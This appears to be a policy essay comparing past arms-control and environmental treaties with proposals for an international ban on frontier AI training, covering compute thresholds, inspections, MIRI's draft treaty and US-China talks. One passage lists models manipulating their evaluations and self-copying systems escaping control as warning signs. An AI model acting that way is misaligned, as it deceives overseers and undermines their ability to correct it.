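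The Chemical Weapons Convention has been weakest against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In 2022 the United States accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of failing to meet their commitments (Hernández and Quinn, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, 2022). The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

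### Trade penalties for outsiders

In 1978, almost a decade before there was a treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These sprays had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World CFC production fell, but the chemicals remained legal in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and growth in those uses had reversed much of the fall by the mid-1980s.

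The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered all the main uses of CFCs and required members to stop trading them with non-members. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. From 1990, richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Members have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

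A few large companies made most CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes, which helped the ban succeed. Outsiders can also detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and a year later they used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. A forbidden training run releases nothing comparable that a foreign station could measure.

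A group of states could impose similar trade penalties without a treaty, for example by denying chips to any country that allowed banned training. The Montreal Protocol's penalties worked partly because its members already included most of the world's CFC producers and buyers. A coalition without China would have much less trade to withhold.

### What the statistics show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the most comprehensive review of treaties' effects. Its search of 24,096 records found 224 studies that tried to measure such effects. The review could combine the results of 82 studies, which covered 53 treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime affairs had no measurable benefit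 on average.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies were the only design feature associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it.

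These results suggest that a small group that can impose penalties would enforce an AI ban better than a large one that only exchanges information. Inspections may still be useful, because the review measured the average effect of each kind of provision, and penalties often depend on inspections to identify violators. A dictator's disregard for a human rights treaty is also weak evidence about whether states would obey a limit on chips.

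The effects were also largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty. They were much smaller when measured from ratification, and there were none when measured from the date the treaty took legal force (Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). Negotiations and public promises may change behaviour more than the legal duty does, in which case a political commitment might achieve much of what a treaty would. Or governments may sign after they have already decided to change.

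That second explanation raises a problem for every study of treaties. States tend to sign treaties they already mean to follow, which researchers call selection. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon and the other 20 want it. If only the 80 sign a ban, and ten of the others then build the weapon, the failure rate is 0% among members and 50% among outsiders. The treaty looks highly effective even though it changed nobody's behaviour.

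Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still constrain them later. For example, a new government might want nuclear weapons but hesitate to expel the inspectors its predecessor admitted, because expelling them would reveal its plans.

The best attempt to separate the NPT's effect from existing differences between members and outsiders is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, reviewed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. They compared members with outsiders that had been about equally likely to join, based on factors such as their circumstances and past behaviour. They estimated that outsiders had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those rates stayed constant,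 about 50% of outsiders and 11% of members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years.

The method can't account for ambitions that governments successfully hide, although these would have to be very influential to reverse the result. Of 13 earlier studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu examined, only six linked the NPT to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

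Famous cases are weaker evidence still, because there are few of them and they differ in several ways at once. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, but it also covered weapons that are unusually easy to hide, so we can't tell from its failure how much inspectors would have helped. Bans can also seem to succeed because cheating goes undetected. In 1988, someone who counted only proven violations would have found little evidence of Soviet cheating. Even if ten comparable bans had all held, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would still hold about one time in 20.

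### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons, even when a deal would save both sides money, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating can also reveal secrets that help the other side attack. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also endanger the monitored state, the two sides make no deal.

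Their model shows how much monitoring deterrence requires. Suppose a state gets a reward worth *S* for keeping an agreement. In each period, a secret weapons programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. The state loses the reward if it succeeds or is caught, but success leaves it better off by *G* than punishment would. Ignoring the discount on future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

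[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the other side needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a programme that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 20%, it needs about a 63% chance of detection. A shorter breakout time therefore requires much better detection, which is a problem for an AI ban as training gets cheaper.

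States don't need inspections when outsiders can see for themselves whether a limit is being kept. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships and had no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them. The same governments failed to limit air forces, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain feared that they would discover how poorly prepared its armed forces were.

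Iraq was a more extreme case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and the offices of Saddam Hussein's security service. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iran now cites a fear similar to Saddam's.

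Better inspection methods can sometimes make it possible to verify a ban without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring at one missile factory in each country. A sensor there could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Researchers have proposed trusted computers for data centres that would serve the same purpose.

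### How frontier AI compares

| Forbidden item | Value to a violator | Visible to outsiders? | Who could make it | Who paid for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Scientific credit | No | A small number of laboratories | Scientists, through delay |
| Cloned babies | Low | Not before birth | Skilled fertility clinics | National authorities |
| Exported nuclear and missile technology | High | Sometimes | A few supplier countries at first | Suppliers, through lost sales |
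| Large warships | High | Yes | A few naval powers | Each power's own intelligence services |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Rarely | Many states | Nobody consistently |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Large plants and tests | Dozens of states | Mainly the United States |
| Chemical weapons | Low for advanced armies | Mainly when used | Most industrial states | All members, through the OPCW |
| CFCs | Moderate, with substitutes | Yes, in the atmosphere | A few large companies at first | Richer members |
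| AI above the threshold | Potentially very high | Large data centres only | A few companies for now | Not yet settled |

Frontier AI most resembles the cases where bans succeeded as long as training it takes enormous amounts of equipment. Few companies make advanced chips, which gives suppliers more leverage than the Nuclear Suppliers Group had over centrifuge parts. A data centre with 100,000 chips is also hard to hide, more like a battleship than a biological laboratory. Both advantages shrink as training needs less equipment.

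AI is harder to ban because it is so valuable. Nixon gave up biological weapons he didn't need, whereas AI companies expect large profits from stronger models and governments expect military power. AI models are also easier to spread than anything else in the table. Pakistan needed years and thousands of machined parts to turn stolen centrifuge designs into bombs, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run it on a small number of chips.

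AI shares the problem that defeated limits on air forces, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Partly for this reason, proposals for military AI agreements usually target specific, well-defined capabilities instead of AI in general, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar governments could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, both civilian and military. That would have done far too much damage to their economies. A very low compute threshold would similarly sacrifice useful AI so that outsiders have less permitted work to distinguish from forbidden work.

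An AI ban would also have to be stricter than the NPT. The world has survived four countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but the notes to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, an AI ban would fail if even one superintelligence were built.

The NPT's main enforcers kept their own nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would have to obey an AI ban themselves. The naval treaties are a better precedent because Britain and the United States scrapped battleships of their own, though they kept cruisers and aircraft carriers that could do some of the same work. Under an AI ban, the leading states would likewise keep systems below the threshold, and they would have less reason to cheat if those systems met most of their needs.

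## What a treaty would add and what weaker agreements can supply

Supporters of an AI treaty expect it to do six jobs. Governments could do most of them, at least in part, by other means.

| Job | What could do it without a treaty | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Set a common rule | Legislatures copy the same compute threshold | One body to interpret and update it |
| Allow inspections | Host governments invite inspectors | A legal duty to keep admitting them |
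| Assure each side that the other has stopped | Inspections and national intelligence | Little by itself, since assurance depends on evidence |
| Settle disputes | A joint commission | A duty to use it |
| Set penalties in advance | A coalition announces its sanctions | The violator's earlier consent to them |
| Outlast a change of government | National statutes | Usually a notice period before a member can leave |

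The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran attempted all six without being a treaty. The US State Department told Congress that it consisted of political commitments and that nobody had signed it. Yet it limited enrichment, admitted inspectors, set up a joint commission with deadlines for settling disputes, and provided a way to restore UN sanctions. It failed at the last job, because Trump withdrew the United States within three years. It also relied on existing treaties. The inspectors came from the IAEA, which has no equivalent for AI, and the Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from the UN Charter.

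The Iran deal's deadlines would also be too slow for AI. Iran could argue for up to 24 days before admitting inspectors to a suspicious site. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit. An AI agreement, whatever its legal form, would need to pause the suspect chips while the two sides argued.

### MIRI's draft treaty

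The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest design for an AI treaty. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips and check how members used them. The head of that body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would be much faster than amending a treaty, though either country could veto a lower limit.

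The draft treaty would give members 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site that inspectors could reach quickly. Members would then update a register of these chips every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any, and count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. Smaller groups of chips could stay outside the declared sites if nobody networked them together. The first 120 days would be risky because a hidden site with only 1,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit, before its owner had to declare it.

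An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and approve it in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for systems such as medical AI and self-driving cars. Any unauthorised run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the finished model could do.

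Only treaty members could own large clusters or AI chip factories, and they would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily sign, because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan doesn't belong to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

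Governments could adopt the draft in stages, starting with transparency measures and adding limits as political support grew. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which developers could train above a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits. More governments might accept this treaty, but it would regulate the most powerful systems rather than ban them.

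### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They also warn that, once in force, it could be threatened by countries that stay outside it and by secret state projects in countries that have joined. Leaders who suspected such a project would have to either live with the risk or abandon the treaty to build superintelligence first, so even a false suspicion could end the agreement.

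A related objection is that the draft leaves the world's chips intact, so a violator could build a forbidden system quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on inspectors and the threat of force to make up for the shorter time a violator would need.

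The draft would also give two governments power over everyone else's computing. India and the EU would have to accept limits they could not vote on, at least until the council expanded. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could act faster and would better reflect who holds power in AI. They expect nearly every other country to follow if the United States and China lead. That seems plausible for countries that import their chips but less certain for Russia.

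The draft would only partly protect secrets. It would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices and require a log of what they looked at, but it couldn't stop them from remembering a clever method.

The cost would be large too. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would be worth about $630 billion. Owners would lose only part of that value, because they could still use their chips for permitted work. But investors who had paid for frontier training would lose much of what they expected to earn. The US government could seize private chips if necessary, but the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

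### Matching laws and supplier clubs

Governments can adopt the same rule without promising one another anything. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that rules in California, New York, the EU, the United Arab Emirates and China already overlap on testing for severe dangers or reporting serious incidents. But these rules let development continue. Reporting an incident is a small burden for a company, so agreement on reporting is weak evidence that governments would match one another's bans. Two countries may also differ in how well they can enforce the same rule. A Chinese regulator would struggle to act against a company that the Communist Party wanted to succeed, and an American one might lose in court.

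Countries without frontier developers could add commercial pressure. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Like the EU AI Act, this requirement would have little effect on a model that a developer kept for its own use.

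A supplier club could make the same demands of chip buyers. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The group has no treaty, but its main condition relies on inspectors who work under one. A chip club would have to create its own inspectorate or hire private auditors.

### A Security Council resolution

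The Security Council can bind every UN member without a new treaty, because they have all accepted the Charter. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could also require every state to forbid training AI systems above a capability threshold. If the United States and China had already agreed, and no other permanent member vetoed it, the Council could do this in days instead of waiting for nearly 200 countries to ratify a treaty.

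Resolution 1540 also shows how little such a duty may achieve. The Council relies mainly on states to report on themselves, and a few had still not filed a first report 15 years after the resolution passed. The Council would have to add inspections and penalties to enforce an AI ban, and any permanent member could veto penalties against itself.

The Iran nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto. Any participant could force a vote on whether to *keep* UN sanctions lifted. A veto would defeat that resolution, so the sanctions would return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The Council could adopt a similar procedure for AI, which would prevent the United States or China from vetoing penalties later. But both would have to accept it first, and governments would still have to apply the restored sanctions, as Russia and China refused to do with those on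 Iran.

### A blacklist of countries

Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, proposed a similar body for AI in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and its membership has since grown from 16 to 40.

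More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026). Officials from other governments evaluate each country or territory. Those that fall short may go on a "grey list", and the worst offenders go on a blacklist. Trager explains that banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries because they fear huge fines and losing access to dollars. An IMF study in 2021 estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

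Many countries reform to get off the list. In October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco after they completed their action plans, according to ANI's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). This shows that listing can change a country's laws and supervision, though it is harder to establish that it reduces money laundering. Listing doesn't work on every country, since Iran and Myanmar remain on the blacklist.

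Trager's proposed AI body would publish safety standards, check whether countries had put them into law, and ask members to trade AI technology only with countries that had. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines from countries that had not, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Companies that rent out computing power would report on how customers used it, much as banks report suspicious payments. International inspectors would not enter laboratories. Trager thinks governments could set this up within months.

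The FATF has had much less success against a great power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but didn't blacklist Russia despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few reluctant members can prevent a listing.

An AI version would have the same weakness. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. The two countries own more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so their membership would make the body much stronger. But each could block its own listing unless countries under review lost their vote. Trager thinks the body would be worth having even if both stayed out at first, because their companies would still want customers and supplies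 in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. He accepts that it couldn't stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

### Warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired the FATF's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that rivals can restrain each other without trust. Wagman thinks the two countries can disagree about censorship, privacy and military AI as long as they agree on the catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself or design its own successors.

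They would agree in advance on a list of warning signs. Wagman's examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their evaluations in more sophisticated ways, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in computing. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before reaching it. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

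Governments might accept this more readily than a permanent limit, because it would restrict them only when the danger was close. But whether safeguards are keeping up is a matter of judgement, and a government with a promising project would be tempted to judge its own safeguards adequate. A workable agreement would need numerical rules, such as an automatic pause if a developer's training compute tripled within six months.

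Most of the warning signs are also hard to see from abroad, because evidence of automated research or manipulated evaluations would be in a company's records. Each government would therefore have to admit inspectors or report unwelcome facts about its own companies. Without that information, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst", as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in a column published by Jewish World Review.

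Sanctions could hurt a small country that cheated, but the main penalty for the United States or China would be that the other resumed its own work. In the earlier example of two states that had promised to stop, that penalty was enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection was at least one in three. Wagman's plan could therefore work between two great powers that were close in ability and could see enough of each other's work. It would fail if the cheater was so far ahead that its rival had no time to catch up.

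### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Official talks then lapsed for two years. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Officials discussed AI in September during wider talks on trade (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

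Xi visited Washington a few days later. On 25 September a White House fact sheet established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange likely in November. The two governments also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. China listed both in its own eight-point account of the summit (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). These written commitments oblige the two sides only to talk. Before the summit Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

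The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would contain, when they would take effect or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua quoted Xi as calling more generally for AI to remain under human control.

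Even if both governments honoured the military agreement, it would restrict how armed forces use AI but not what companies build. During the trip, Trump also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The November talks suggest that the two leaders now find it useful to discuss AI risk in public, but they are weaker evidence that either is ready to limit training.

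Officials would also have to turn any promise into rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes starting with technical exchanges on testing and avoiding binding commitments. Such exchanges couldn't enforce a ban, but they could give the two countries a shared way to measure the capabilities they might later ban.

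The United States and China are building separate forums. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China. The United States was not among them, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

### Ratification and withdrawal

The United States can ratify a formal treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 1999 only 48 senators voted for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. That treaty still isn't in force, because all 44 countries listed in its text must ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. An AI treaty with a similar list would let any country on the list block it from taking effect.

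Congress could instead approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers. Such an agreement would still bind the United States under international law. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties. It is unlikely to resist the Communist Party's leaders, so ratification would depend mainly on whether they wanted a treaty.

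Negotiators would also have to allow for the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after countries began signing it. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, the computation needed would fall 81-fold in four years, so a threshold fixed at signing would be far too high by the time it applied.

Members can usually leave a treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 operations. A notice period would therefore be of little use unless the departing country's chips stayed under inspection, or switched off, until it ended. Even then, a government willing to violate the treaty could expel the inspectors early.

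A treaty also does not bind future presidents very firmly. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. A national statute is harder to undo because only Congress can repeal it, although a president can enforce it half-heartedly. Combining the two would be the most durable arrangement, because the ban would remain in US law even if a president withdrew from the treaty.

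### Whether to pass a domestic law first

One argument for starting with a domestic law is that it would show good faith. Some Chinese officials suspect that AI safety is a pretext for holding China back, and a law that stopped American companies would make that harder to believe. The law would also create the inspectors and records that a treaty would need. The United States has acted ahead of treaties before, when it gave up biological weapons and when it banned most CFC aerosols.

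The opposing argument is that a country that has already stopped has less to offer. In the earlier game where winning is attractive, China would get 4 by continuing after the United States had stopped for good and only 3 by stopping too, so an American ban would remove China's main reason to sign a treaty. But if China also feared the system, it would get 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping. An American ban would then make agreement more likely, because China would no longer have to wonder whether the United States would stop. Whether it is better to ban first or negotiate first therefore depends on how dangerous China thinks superintelligence is.

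Congress could hedge with a ban that lapsed unless China adopted an equivalent one and let others verify it. Even if China wanted to win, it would then be choosing between a payoff of 3 if both countries stopped and 1 if both raced. The deadline would have to be short, because the United States leads by about seven months and could lose that whole lead in a year's pause. China might also doubt the threat to resume, since a Congress that had banned superintelligence because it might kill everyone would have little reason to allow it again.

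NATO used a conditional threat successfully in the Cold War. In 1979 it announced that it would place new missiles in Europe unless talks with Moscow succeeded. It began deploying them in 1983, and a 1987 treaty eliminated that class of missile on both sides. But the threat was not the only cause, because the Soviet Union by then had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending.

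A domestic ban would leave the United States some leverage, because it could stop its own frontier training and still control whether China could buy advanced chips. It tightened those controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Before banning anything, Congress could also require companies to register large chip clusters and admit inspectors. Those measures would not reduce the US lead, and they would let American officials show their Chinese counterparts a working inspection system before asking them to accept one.
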